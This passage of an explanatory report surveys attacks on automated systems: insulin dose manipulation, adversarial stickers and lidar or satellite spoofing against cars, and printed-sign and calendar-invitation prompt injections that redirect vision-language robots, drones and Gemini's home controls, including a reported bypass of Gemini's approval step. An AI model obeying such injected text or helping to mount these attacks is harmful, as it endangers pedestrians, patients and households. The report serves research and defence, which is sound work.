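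Past doses are another such source, since a record of someone's usual insulin use doesn't depend on the latest reading. *PIPAC* (2013) learned a safe range for each person from up to six months of real pump logs and detected single overdoses with a success rate of up to 98%. *Personalized insulin dose manipulation attack and its detection* (Levy-Loboda, Sheetrit and colleagues, 2022) used logs from the pumps and sensors of 47 patients, 34 of them children. It simulated attacks by predicting how each patient's glucose would respond to a false dose. Its detectors found overdoses much more easily than underdoses, and attacks on adults more easily than attacks on children. The study didn't measure how often an attack would have put a patient in danger.

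### Hard limits

GlucOS shows how a fixed limit can constrain a learned model without anyone having to understand the model. The learned model proposes a dose, and a much simpler program calculates its own from the current readings. The learned model can give at most three hours' worth of background insulin, the amount a person needs even without eating, more than the simple program would. For someone who needs 0.8 units an hour, that is 2.4 units. If the model adds insulin for a meal that never comes, the glucose the body continually produces should use up the extra insulin over the next three hours.

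Seven people used GlucOS to manage their diabetes, and its designers also tested it in simulations with malicious models. The designers assumed the sensor's readings could be trusted. With a false reading of 300, the simple program would also calculate too high a dose of insulin, so the limit would rise along with the error. A limit that protects against false readings has to be fixed in advance or based on the person's past insulin use.

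Reaching a delivery limit can also trigger an alert. According to the FDA's record of the Omnipod 5 recall, users are alerted to check their blood glucose when it stays high and the pump has reached its maximum automated delivery. A leak can set off this alert, although the alert can't detect leaks directly. A sensor stuck at a false 300 could also set it off. A finger-prick test would then expose the error, but the pump would already have delivered the maximum.

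Sometimes a reading of 300 is true. The person in the example would then need 4 units, and a limit of 1 would leave their glucose high until they approved more. Too little insulin is usually safer than too much, because high glucose takes longer to kill than low glucose and the person can still add insulin. Stopping the pump completely at every suspicious reading would be a poor substitute for a limit, because an attacker could cut off someone's insulin by repeatedly setting off the alarm.

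## Altered road signs and false sensor signals against cars

Like an automated insulin pump, a self-driving car acts on its sensor readings without waiting for approval, but an error in the car can hurt someone within seconds instead of hours. An attacker may not need to break into the car, because its cameras and other sensors respond to whatever is beside the road. The best-known attack of this kind used only a few stickers on a stop sign.

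### Stickers on a stop sign

An attacker who tampers with a medical image can change the file pixel by pixel. Stickers on a sign have to work in every picture that an approaching camera takes, from near and far, from different angles and in different light. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, dealt with this by optimising one pattern over many pictures at once. They photographed signs under varied conditions, then made further variations by cropping the pictures and changing their brightness. In simplified form, a program looks for the pattern d that solves:

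$$\min_{d}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta,\, x_i + T_i(d),\, y^{*})$$

Here x_i is one of N pictures, T_i fits the pattern to the sign in that picture, and y* is the false label the attacker wants. The loss L is small when the model gives that label, so the program finds a pattern that works well on average across the pictures, not just from one viewpoint. The researchers also confined the pattern to patches that look like graffiti and penalised colours a printer can't reproduce.

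The researchers' main classifier chose among 17 common US signs and was right 91% of the time on test images. When they put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, the classifier misclassified it as "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 still photographs, taken from 5 to 40 feet away. Some of these results were close, such as 37% for the speed limit and 31% for the stop sign at one angle. The researchers then mounted a phone on a car and filmed the sign while driving toward it at up to 20 miles per hour. The stickers worked in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. Against a second classifier, stickers made the same way worked in 80% of still photographs and 87.5% of frames.

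Both targets were stand-alone classifiers that the researchers had built themselves, not systems from a car. The phone only recorded video, and no vehicle reacted to the sign. The researchers also knew the classifiers' weights and cropped each picture by hand. When they used partly random crops instead, the first classifier gave the chosen false label to 70% of pictures on average, and the second to 60%.

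A car's software must first use a detector to find the sign in the scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the stickers did not work on the usual detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues then made an improved version that fooled a detector, but this did not establish what would happen in a real car.

### Tests on Teslas

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes an attack on the lane detection of a Tesla Model S. Hiding a lane line from the camera took patches so conspicuous that the researchers expected a driver to notice them. Adding a false line was easier. When they put a few small stickers on the road at an intersection, the car's Autosteer function treated them as a continuation of the line on its right and steered into the oncoming lane. According to the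 lab, the steering relied only on what the cameras detected, and the car did not check whether the new lane was for oncoming traffic.

Tesla replied that this was not a real-world concern because drivers can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to. It did not announce a change to lane detection. The lab had also broken into the car's computer and steered the car with a gamepad, but Tesla said it had fixed the main flaw behind that attack before the lab reported it. The tested software dates from 2018, so the lane test is weak evidence about Teslas sold today.

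McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a test in which researchers added a two-inch piece of tape to a 35 mph speed limit sign. The Mobileye EyeQ3 camera in a Tesla Model S read the sign as 85 mph, and the car sped up by itself, according to InsideEVs. The figure in the title of MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) is the difference between the true and false limits.

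Fox Business' *Tesla Model S tricked into accelerating 50 mph by security researchers* reports that newer Model S cars did not use Mobileye cameras or read speed limit signs. Neither Tesla nor Mobileye had plans to fix the older cars. McAfee's researchers called their test "highly academic", but Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at Duke University, told Fortune (2020) that the weakness was not specific to Tesla or Mobileye.

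*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled the sign recognition of one commercial car in real driving conditions. Because the test covered only one system and researchers rarely publish attacks that fail, the result does not show how common the weakness was.

### Why most sign attacks failed on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent cars from best-selling brands against previously published attacks. They presented the results in February 2025 at NDSS, a security conference. They agreed with the manufacturers not to name the cars. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both.

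The researchers recreated three methods of hiding a sign, including the later version of Eykholt and colleagues' stickers. The cars' software is secret, so they designed the stickers on two public models and hoped the effect would carry over to the cars. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign, method and public model, driving past each one three times.

Only two of the 30 combinations (6.7%) worked. In the original papers, the methods had succeeded an average of 51.6% of the time against models that the attacker had not used to design the stickers. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. One of the three methods had reportedly worked on a commercial car before, but it failed on all four cars in this test.

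An attack that works 20% of the time has about a 50% chance of failing all three runs, so the 28 failures may include some attacks that sometimes work. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, while they tested only one model from each of four brands.

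One likely reason for the failures is that many cars store the signs they have recognised. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved every time as if the sign were still there.

To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during the whole approach, because one second of correct recognition can be enough to store it. To create a false sign, the attack has to work only once. Suppose the approach has m stretches, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and an attack works in each stretch with independent probability p:

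$$P(\text{real sign stays hidden}) = p^m \qquad P(\text{false sign appears}) = 1-(1-p)^m$$

With p = 50% and five stretches, the attacker would hide a real sign 3% of the time but create a false one 97% of the time.

Wang and colleagues used this reasoning to reassess the three hiding methods, with printed stop signs and public models. The table compares the average success rate per frame, the usual measure in earlier papers, with the estimated rate for a car's whole approach to the sign.

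| Hiding method | Known model, per frame | Known model, whole approach | Unknown models, per frame | Unknown models, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 (Eykholt and colleagues' method) | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Two of the methods seem to work better over a whole approach when the attacker doesn't know the model. This may be because those figures are averages across six models, so an attack that works throughout the approach on one model can raise the average.

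The reassessment by Wang and colleagues weakens the claim that a high success rate per frame would make a car miss a sign. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames, so fooling 84.8% of them would be more than enough. But if the car stores the signs it recognises, recognising the sign correctly in the remaining 15% might be enough for the car to register it. However, the stickers Eykholt and colleagues used made a stop sign look like a speed limit sign to the classifier instead of hiding it. Wang and colleagues did not test that kind of attack, and its result would depend on whether a car replaces a stored sign when it later recognises a different one.

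Storing signs can't fully explain why attacks failed, because the only car that did not store them resisted every attack, and the only car fooled by any attack was one that stored them. Many of the stickers probably failed because they were designed on a public model and their effect did not carry over to the car's own model.

The test conditions also favoured the cars. The researchers drove at 5 mph for safety, so each car had about 13 seconds to recognise a sign over the last 30 metres. At 30 mph it would have just over two seconds, so hiding the sign from it might be easier.

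Storing signs also makes a car more vulnerable to false ones. The researchers estimate that the SIB method would create a false stop sign 64.2% of the time on models the attacker didn't know, about five times its rate for hiding a real one. They did not test this on the four cars. A false stop sign could make a car brake on a fast road, where the driver behind would not expect it.

### Adding and removing objects with lasers

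Many self-driving cars also use lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to measure distances. These distances form a cloud of points that shows the surfaces around the car. An attacker can use a laser to add false reflections, so that a nonexistent object appears in the cloud, or to overwhelm the real reflections, so that a real object disappears from it.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested this at road speeds in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, also presented at NDSS in 2025. Earlier tests had reached at most 5 km/h and a range of 15 metres. The researchers built a roadside device that could aim at a moving car's lidar from 110 metres away. A person then drove the car at up to 60 km/h (37 mph) toward a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane.

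The table gives the attack's success rate at 60 km/h for two lidars, each with its own object detector. It also shows how often each detector missed the pedestrian without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, attack success | Livox Horizon, missed without attack | Hesai AT128, attack success | Hesai AT128, missed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
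| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |

With the Livox lidar, the attack kept the pedestrian hidden almost all the time until the car was 20 metres away. Sato and colleagues give 20 metres as the braking distance at 60 km/h, not counting reaction time. If a car at that speed first detected a pedestrian in its path from 20 metres away and took 0.3 seconds to react, it would travel five metres before braking and hit the pedestrian at about 30 km/h.

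The Hesai lidar marks its own pulses, probably by varying the interval between them, so that it can reject pulses from other sources. Manufacturers introduced this feature, called pulse fingerprinting, to stop lidars from interfering with one another. The researchers designed a stronger attack that worked well against it at long range. But at 20 to 30 metres the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack as with it, so the attack may have had no effect there. A car that detected the pedestrian at 30 metres, with the same reaction time, could stop with about five metres to spare.

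No computer was driving in those runs, so for a complete test the researchers used a small development vehicle controlled by Autoware, a popular open-source driving program. The vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car when there was no attack, but hit it at no more than 5 km/h when there was one. In a separate test at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped in front of a wall that existed only in its lidar data and stayed there while the attack continued.

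The researchers hid a pedestrian at 60 km/h and caused a collision at walking pace, but in separate tests. The development vehicle also had an older lidar, and creating the false wall depended on its predictable scanning pattern. Newer lidars that randomise their timing can block this attack.

*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes a lidar attack that uses ordinary flat mirrors instead of a laser. The mirrors redirect the lidar's own beams, which can make objects appear or disappear. The attack disrupted Autoware's object detection and led to dangerous driving behaviour. The researchers used a driving simulator to test different arrangements safely. Randomised timing and pulse fingerprinting would probably do little against this attack, because the reflected pulses come from the car's own lidar.

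### Projected images and false positions

A projector can cast a false sign or obstacle onto a road, a wall or another vehicle, and a camera may not distinguish it from a real object. *MobilBye* (2019) describes a camera-spoofing attack on a driver-assistance system that reads signs and warns about the distance to the car ahead. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers, mentions a version that switches the projection on and off in short bursts to avoid detection. A projection could end before a driver understood it, but a car that stores signs might still act on it. Three of the four cars in Wang and colleagues' study stored signs after one second, though the researchers used physical signs, not projections.

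An attacker can use false satellite signals to distort a car's estimate of its position. One method is to imitate the genuine signals, slowly overpower them and then shift the estimated position. Zhang and colleagues note that this method is often accurate only to within metres. A car two metres wide has 75 centimetres on each side in a 3.5-metre lane, so a one-metre error is enough to put it over a line, though an attacker without precise control of the error can't choose which line.

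Self-driving cars normally combine satellite data with motion sensors, cameras or lidar, so a false satellite position has less effect. The survey describes one attack that is timed for moments when the satellite signal has unusual influence over the combined position estimate. In the tests, this made cars leave the road.

Some vehicles calculate their position by matching lidar data to their surroundings, and an attacker can also corrupt that calculation. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes a laser attack on vehicles that follow a known route, such as autonomous buses, and assumes that they find their position from lidar alone. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues made such attacks more successful in cities and indoors, where the many real features had limited earlier attacks. They also developed a defence that compares the lidar position with the movement recorded by the vehicle's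 motion sensors, because a laser can make the surroundings seem to shift but doesn't make those sensors register an acceleration.

### From a false signal to a collision

A wrong sensor reading passes through several stages before it can cause a crash. The car's software detects objects, tracks them from frame to frame, predicts where they will go, plans a path, and steers or brakes. Any stage may remove the error, and a person or another part of the car may still prevent a collision.

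| Attack | What could still prevent a collision |
|---|---|
| Hidden stop sign | A map that includes the sign, a driver, detection of crossing traffic |
| Raised speed limit | A map with the correct limit, a driver, braking for vehicles ahead |
| False lane line | A map of the lanes, a driver, detection of oncoming traffic |
| Pedestrian removed from lidar | Cameras, radar, emergency braking |
| False obstacle | Cameras and radar, or enough distance to the vehicle behind |
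| False satellite position | Motion sensors, lidar, cameras that see the lane |

Maps help most with permanent signs. If a stop sign is on the map, the car can stop even when its camera misses the sign. Maps are less useful for temporary signs at roadworks, and many ordinary cars may not use maps to detect signs. Wang and colleagues found 13 brands with sign recognition, and for 12 of them found no evidence that the system used anything except a camera.

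A missed stop sign causes a collision only if someone is crossing and neither side brakes in time. Removing a pedestrian from lidar data is a more direct attack, because it hides the person the car needs to avoid. But automatic emergency braking often uses radar, which a laser aimed at the lidar doesn't affect. An attacker could try to deceive the radar too, which would require more equipment and more precise timing.

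Tracking and prediction can either suppress an error or make it worse. A tracking program can keep track of an object that disappears for a frame or two, so an attacker has to hide it for longer. *ATLAS* (2026) simulates laser attacks on 195 recorded drives to test detectors that combine several frames. A false object has to seem close to make a car brake hard, but a convincing one is difficult to create at close range because the lidar records so many points there. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could instead create a moving object farther away, which the car might predict will cross its path.

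Whether an attack works also depends on the driving software. Apollo, an open-source system from the Chinese company Baidu, doesn't predict the movement of objects that move too slowly, so a published attack that relies on a false prediction for a parked car may fail against it. The survey covers only cars that handle detection, prediction and planning in separate modules, so its conclusions may not hold for cars in which a single neural network does most of the driving.

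Combining different sensors, known as sensor fusion, is the most general of these defences because an attack on one sensor leaves the others intact. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that, of 59 attacks on detection or positioning, researchers had tested only 4 against a system that combined sensors. High success rates for the other 55 are therefore weak evidence of how well those attacks would work on cars that use sensor fusion.

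Fusion also requires a rule for when sensors disagree. Suppose an attacker can deceive the lidar 96% of the time and the camera 5% of the time, independently. If the car brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, the attacker can hide a real obstacle only 4.8% of the time but create a false one 96.2% of the time. If the car brakes only when both detect one, the two figures are reversed. Braking for either sensor is usually safer for pedestrians, but it makes the car easier to stop with a false obstacle. Real systems weigh their sensors in more complicated ways. The survey cites an attack that controls the combined result by manipulating only the lidar, as well as physical objects designed to deceive the camera and lidar together.

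A car could also respond to signs of an attack. Sato and colleagues point out that using a laser to hide objects from lidar leaves a distinctive random pattern in the data, which software should be able to detect. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to detection. Slowing down would be a sensible first response because it shortens the braking distance and gives the other sensors more time. Stopping at once could be dangerous on a fast road, and an attacker could trigger such stops to block traffic.

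### Driverless cars in service

The tests on commercial cars were of driver-assistance systems, and Tesla, in its reply about the lane stickers, relied on the driver to take over. A driverless taxi has nobody to do that. Sato and colleagues note that Waymo runs such taxis in several US cities, including Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. If a service gave half a million rides a week, even an attack that succeeded on one ride in a million would succeed about once every two weeks.

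None of these experiments involved a robotaxi in service. Sato and colleagues saw no major technical obstacle to using their device on public roads, but acknowledged that companies such as Waymo may have countermeasures. Before publishing, they informed several companies that make self-driving cars with lidar. The researchers' equipment is expensive, and someone who only wants to stop a robotaxi can do so by standing in front of it.

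Stickers on a road sign are much cheaper than equipment that sends false sensor signals, and they keep working after the attacker has left. If they fool one car, they may fool every passing car with the same cameras and software, so a fleet of identical vehicles could repeat the mistake all day. The fleet's operator would be more likely to notice the pattern than the owner of a single car, and could route the whole fleet away from the sign until someone cleaned it.

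## Written commands that redirect robots, drones and home devices

Some robots and drones use a vision-language model to decide what to do next. The model can read, so an attacker can give it a command by putting writing in front of its camera. Such a command can change the machine's decision directly, for example from waiting at a crossing to driving on, whereas the stickers that fooled traffic-sign classifiers could only change which sign the classifier recognised.

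In such a machine, the model receives the camera image and the operator's instructions together and responds in words. It may describe the scene, compare the options and finish with an action, such as stopping or landing on the left-hand roof. Ordinary control software then turns that action into motor commands. The machine can therefore act on an error in the model's response immediately, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does no harm until someone follows it.

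A robot that works among people has to read some of the writing around it, such as the signs road workers hold up, and a delivery robot may have to read house numbers. An attacker's text reaches the model through the same camera as these signs, so the attack is a physical form of indirect prompt injection.

### How CHAI designs a sign

Holding up a sign with a simple order often fails. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe a driving system that correctly stayed still for pedestrians when they showed it a sign with an order to proceed. After they slightly changed the sign's colours and kept the same word, the system drove on. They therefore built a method that searches for the wording and the look of a sign together. In simplified form, it solves:

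$$\max_{w,\,c}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(p,\; g(x_i, w, c)) = y_i^{*}\big]$$

Here w is the wording, c is the colours, and g adds the sign to x_i, one of n pictures of the scene. The model f receives the edited picture and its usual task instructions p. The term in brackets is 1 if the model gives the answer the attacker wants, y_i*, and 0 otherwise. The whole expression is the share of pictures on which the sign works. The method behind the stop-sign stickers also averaged over many pictures.

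An attacker can't try every combination of phrase and colours, because even ten phrases, with the usual 16.8 million colours for both the letters and the background, give almost 3 quadrillion combinations. So the method starts with a second language model, which suggests short phrases and learns from the ones that fail. A search program then tries phrases and colours together, focusing on the kinds of combination that have worked so far.

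The attacker needs to know the robot's task instructions and be able to test signs on the same model beforehand, but doesn't need the model's weights or any physical contact with the robot. Such an attack is realistic if the robot runs on a commercial model that anyone can pay to use, and less so if the maker keeps both the model and the instructions private.

### Landing, driving and tracking

Burbano and colleagues tested the signs on GPT-4o and on InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model that anyone can download. In the landing task, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one for an emergency landing. In the driving task, the attacker wanted a car to do something unsafe, such as drive into a crossing while people were on it. In the tracking task, a police drone was looking for a missing patrol car, and the attacker had put false markings on another car.

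The table gives results for GPT-4o. SceneTAP is an earlier method that designs text for each picture separately, without this kind of search. The last column covers pictures that the search had not used.

| Task | No sign | SceneTAP | CHAI | CHAI, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 6.3% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Driving | 6.2% | 55.7% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 77.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |

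The paper's introduction gives a success rate of up to 95.5% for tracking, but its detailed results are 92.0% for GPT-4o and 92.5% for InternVL.

InternVL was harder to redirect than GPT-4o on new pictures, where CHAI succeeded in 51% to 67% of cases. It was also less reliable even without an attack. In the driving task, it gave the answer the attacker wanted 33% of the time with no sign in view, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. The researchers think GPT-4o was easier to redirect because it is better at reading text. If so, making robots better at reading signs could also make them easier to attack.

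Wording mattered more than appearance in most tests. In the landing task with GPT-4o, poorly chosen words in the best colours worked 6.3% of the time, well-chosen words in plain colours 25.5%, and well-chosen words in the best colours 72.8%. Alvaro Cardenas, a professor who co-led the work, compares the models to a black box in UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* and says the team is still trying to understand why their answers vary.

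Most of these figures measure wrong answers about still pictures, but the researchers also ran the landing task as a continuous flight in a simulator. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but with a sign it landed on a roof strewn with debris in 92% of flights, even though its height, viewing angle and the light changed throughout.

### A small car in a corridor

For a physical test, the researchers used a small robotic car in a university building and parked a second one in front of it as an obstacle. They printed the signs on paper and placed them on the obstacle or beside it. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly ordered the car forward in 4.3% of cases. This rose to 87.8% with the sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with the sign beside it. For InternVL, the rate rose from 17.4% without a sign to 54.3% with the sign on the obstacle and 42.1% with the sign beside it.

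These rates appear to count the model's decisions on photographs from the car's camera, not collisions. The car was small, and the corridor had no people in it. The test is good evidence that a printed sign still works under real lighting and camera distortion, but weaker evidence about what would happen in traffic.

GPT-4o's explanations make the error look worse because they mentioned the other car and the risk of a collision if its own car moved forward. The model still told its own car to move forward because the sign suggested it was safe. Medical models made a similar mistake when patients' records contained false notes.

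Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also redirected the driving system, so passers-by who might otherwise remove a suspicious sign may not understand it.

### An attacker who knows almost nothing

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, assumed a weaker attacker who knows the system's name, which is often public, but can't test signs on the system and doesn't know what the user has asked it to do. The researchers chose the wording and position of the text in advance using other, publicly available models.

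In a small preliminary test, all four models followed a written command addressed to them by name and ignored one addressed to someone else. Two followed a command that had no name. Giving each robot a secret name might therefore help a little, but it would not stop commands that use no name.

In simulated streets and buildings, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in most combinations of model and task. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the main exception, at 16% to 35%, possibly because it was worse at reading text in images. The researchers then put printed text in the path of a wheeled robot that navigated with one of six models, and the attack succeeded 80% to 98% of the time.

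Success fell sharply with distance, from between 81% and 99% across the six models at one metre to between 5% and 36% at five. A sign that works at one metre would have to be ten times as wide to look the same at ten. A slow indoor robot will come close enough to read text on a paper bag, but a car at 50 km/h covers almost 14 metres every second, so an attack on it would need a much larger sign.

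These percentages are not directly comparable with CHAI's. Ling and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model's answer contained the word the attacker wanted, so an answer that quoted the sign but refused to follow it could count as a success. A CHAI attack counted only if it changed the model's choice, which is a stricter test, but CHAI's attacker also knew more.

Ling and colleagues tested models from 2024, and newer ones are not necessarily safer. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested how 12 models for wearable devices, including Gemini 3 Flash, responded to text in the scene, and found that models with stronger reasoning were not reliably more resistant. The attacks worked best when the model had to make a judgement or give directions, as a robot's planner also does.

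### Models that produce movements directly

Some robots act without a written plan, using a vision-language-action model that turns images and an instruction into movements, such as how far to shift an arm and whether to close its gripper. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes eight attacks on four such models through their sensors. Six disturbed the cameras with lasers, projected light, electromagnetic interference or ultrasound. The other two used inaudible signals to drown out the user's spoken instruction or add a false one.

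The researchers tested the attacks in a simulator, then on a real robot arm that had to pick up a block and put it somewhere else. The table shows how many of ten attempts succeeded with each model for four of the eight attacks.

| Model | No attack | Camera blinded by laser | Projected image | Instruction drowned out | False instruction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
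| OpenVLA-OFT | 8 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| π0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| π0-fast | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

The false instruction, an order not to move, stopped OpenVLA-OFT every time but hardly affected the two π0 models. The contrast was similar in the simulator, where OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from at least 94% to 7% or less. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to a part of OpenVLA-OFT that makes it follow instructions more closely. The π0 models may partly have memorised which movements go with which scene. That would protect them from a false command, but it could also make them slow to respond to a real order to stop.

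Most of these attacks disrupt the robot without giving the attacker control of it. The researchers measured whether the robot finished its task, so an arm that stopped safely and an arm that struck something both counted as failures. They saw the gripper drop objects, pick up the wrong ones and collide with its surroundings, and the arm sometimes moved erratically. Any of these errors could injure someone working beside a strong arm, but CHAI's approach would be more useful to an attacker who wanted a particular movement.

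Adversarial training helped against the camera attacks. When the researchers mixed attacked images into the training data, OpenVLA's success in one set of simulated tasks under ultrasound blurring rose from 0% to 66.6%. The models' success on clean images fell by about three percentage points. But the training used the same kinds of attack as the test, and OpenVLA still failed almost completely against one of them in some tasks.

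### A calendar invitation that opened the windows

An assistant that controls a home can also turn text into movement, even when the attacker is far away. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated this on the live version of Google's Gemini assistant, using their own accounts.

The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions hidden in its title. When the victim later asks Gemini about upcoming events, one part of the assistant fetches the calendar entries and passes them, including the hidden instructions, to the main model. After the victim's next ordinary reply, the model uses another part of the assistant to open the windows or turn on the boiler.

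Google had tried to prevent this kind of chain by letting only the main model start other parts of the assistant. The safeguard failed because the main model had read the attacker's text. The attacker needed only the victim's email address and no special equipment, although some calendar settings block invitations from strangers. The victim also needed to have windows or a boiler that Gemini could control.

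Nassi and colleagues rated the overall risk of 14 possible outcomes with a method adapted from car security, which combines the likelihood of an attack with its worst effect on money, daily life, safety or privacy. They rated opening the windows as a critical risk and turning on the boiler as a high one. They reported that 73% of the threats were high to critical, but their list gives 10 of 14, or 71%.

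The overall ratings overstate the danger of injury. The windows received the top overall rating because someone might photograph the resident through them. Their safety rating was one level lower, because a burglar could climb in. The boiler's safety rating was only moderate. None of the 14 outcomes reached the top level for safety, which the researchers reserved for threats to life. But the harm depends on the home, and a small child could fall to their death from an open window on a high floor.

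The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. In its statement in the paper, Google calls the scenarios theoretical, although the researchers had filmed them working. Google added more requests for user approval, including for controlling devices, improved its detection of hidden instructions and made web links harder to misuse. It then reran the original attacks and many variations in its own tests and reported that the defences held.

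Nassi and colleagues estimated that their recommended defences would reduce the risk from attacks on the windows to medium and from attacks on the boiler to low. They based this estimate on their judgement of how much harder the attack would become, not on a new test of Gemini.

The security company SafeBreach, where one of the three researchers worked, later found a way around the approval step. According to IT之家's *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用特殊构造通知信息为AI“下毒”* (2026), crafted phone notifications could make Gemini treat an action as approved by the user, including one involving smart-home devices. SafeBreach reported this in August 2025, and Google improved its detection that November to counter it. Google has since written that indirect prompt injection is not a problem you "solve" and move on from.

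### How many machines are exposed

None of these studies counts the robots and vehicles that depended on vision-language models in late 2026, and their descriptions of the market differ. Lu and colleagues write that models that produce movements are increasingly used in factories, healthcare and homes, but much of their evidence comes from robot makers' websites. Ling and colleagues report that vision-language models in driving mostly describe scenes or help engineers understand a car's decisions, because they respond too slowly for the safety-critical parts of driving. Cardenas expects the models to play a major role in robots in the future.

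Home assistants are the clearest case of exposure today. Gemini already controls devices in people's homes, and *Google rolls out an update that finally tightens the screws on Gemini* (Diaz, 2026) reports a large update to its home version in October 2026. These assistants control fewer dangerous objects than systems that drive cars or move robot arms. The most widespread systems therefore seem to be the less dangerous ones, although this could change quickly if companies put the same models into household robots.

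The risk depends more on where robots work and what their models control than on how many robots there are. In a locked warehouse, the owner put up most of the text a robot's camera picks up, but anyone who passes a delivery robot on a pavement can hold up text in front of it. If the model only describes the scene to an operator, the operator can still notice an error.

### Treating written text as data

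The most direct defence is to stop the model from treating text in the scene as a command. Ling and colleagues tried telling the model to ignore such text and, separately, using software to find and cover writing in the image. Covering all writing worked best, but it hid signs the robot needed. Covering only suspicious keywords kept more useful signs visible but let more attacks through, because an attack can use ordinary words.

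*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested attacks that use printed signs on models that plan a robot arm's movements. A warning in the prompt, a second check of the plan and covering the text each made the attacks succeed much less often, but by how much depended on the model. A manufacturer would therefore have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model.

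Nassi and colleagues suggest comparing what an assistant does with and without the outside material. If Gemini would open a window only after reading a calendar entry, the entry probably caused the action, and the assistant should ask the user first. A robot could make the same comparison by planning once with the writing visible and once with it covered. If the writing makes the plan riskier, the robot could wait for help. Planning twice would roughly double the computing time, which is less of a problem for a slow robot than for a car.

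A robot could also accept only signed messages from people it knows. Burbano and colleagues consider this workable in a household but not in a street or a disaster zone, where strangers may have urgent and legitimate instructions. They argue that the robot has to judge whether an instruction suits its situation and mission. In a simple version, a stranger's sign could make the robot more cautious but never less. This would prevent people from using a sign to send the robot into a crowd, though anyone could still use one to stop it.

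### Asking before acting

Asking the user to approve a risky action works well for a window or a boiler, because a few seconds' delay does no harm. Nassi and colleagues also suggest a countdown with a cancel button, a notice after every action and an easy way to reverse it. Being able to reverse an action helps if a window has just opened, but not if a robot arm has already hit someone.

SafeBreach's attack shows why the model shouldn't decide whether the user has agreed. Ordinary software could instead read the device and the action from the command itself, display them in fixed wording and wait for the user to tap the screen. The model then couldn't disguise the request or mistake an unrelated "yes" for approval. But if people see these requests too often, they will start tapping without reading.

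Most movements happen too quickly for a person to approve them first. A robot travelling at 1 metre per second reaches a person 2 metres away in 2 seconds, which leaves little time to read and answer an approval request.

### A controller that can refuse

A stronger safeguard is a separate controller that checks each movement command before it reaches the motors. It can be a simple program with fixed rules and its own sensors. If it uses a distance sensor instead of a camera, a written command can't influence it, because the sensor doesn't detect text.

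Suppose the controller needs t seconds to react, the robot moves at speed v and its brakes slow it by a metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is:

$$D = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 1 metre per second squared, a robot needs 0.7 metres to stop from 1 metre per second and 2.4 metres from 2 metres per second. The controller blocks any command that would bring the robot closer to an obstacle than this distance plus a margin for error. In the corridor test, such a rule could have stopped the car before it hit the one in front, regardless of how the sign affected GPT-4o's output.

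The controller works regardless of how the model makes decisions, as the fixed dose limits on an insulin pump do. It also works for models that produce movements directly, without a written plan that a filter could inspect. But it can only enforce rules that it can check with its sensors.

| Redirected action | What a separate controller could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Car drives toward an obstacle | Distance and speed | Someone who steps out too late for the car to stop |
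| Drone lands on the wrong roof | Whether the surface is flat and clear | A clear roof where the attacker is waiting |
| Robot arm lets go of an object | The arm's position, speed and force | Whether the object is hot, sharp or heavy |
| Drone follows the wrong car | Height, speed and forbidden areas | The wrong target |
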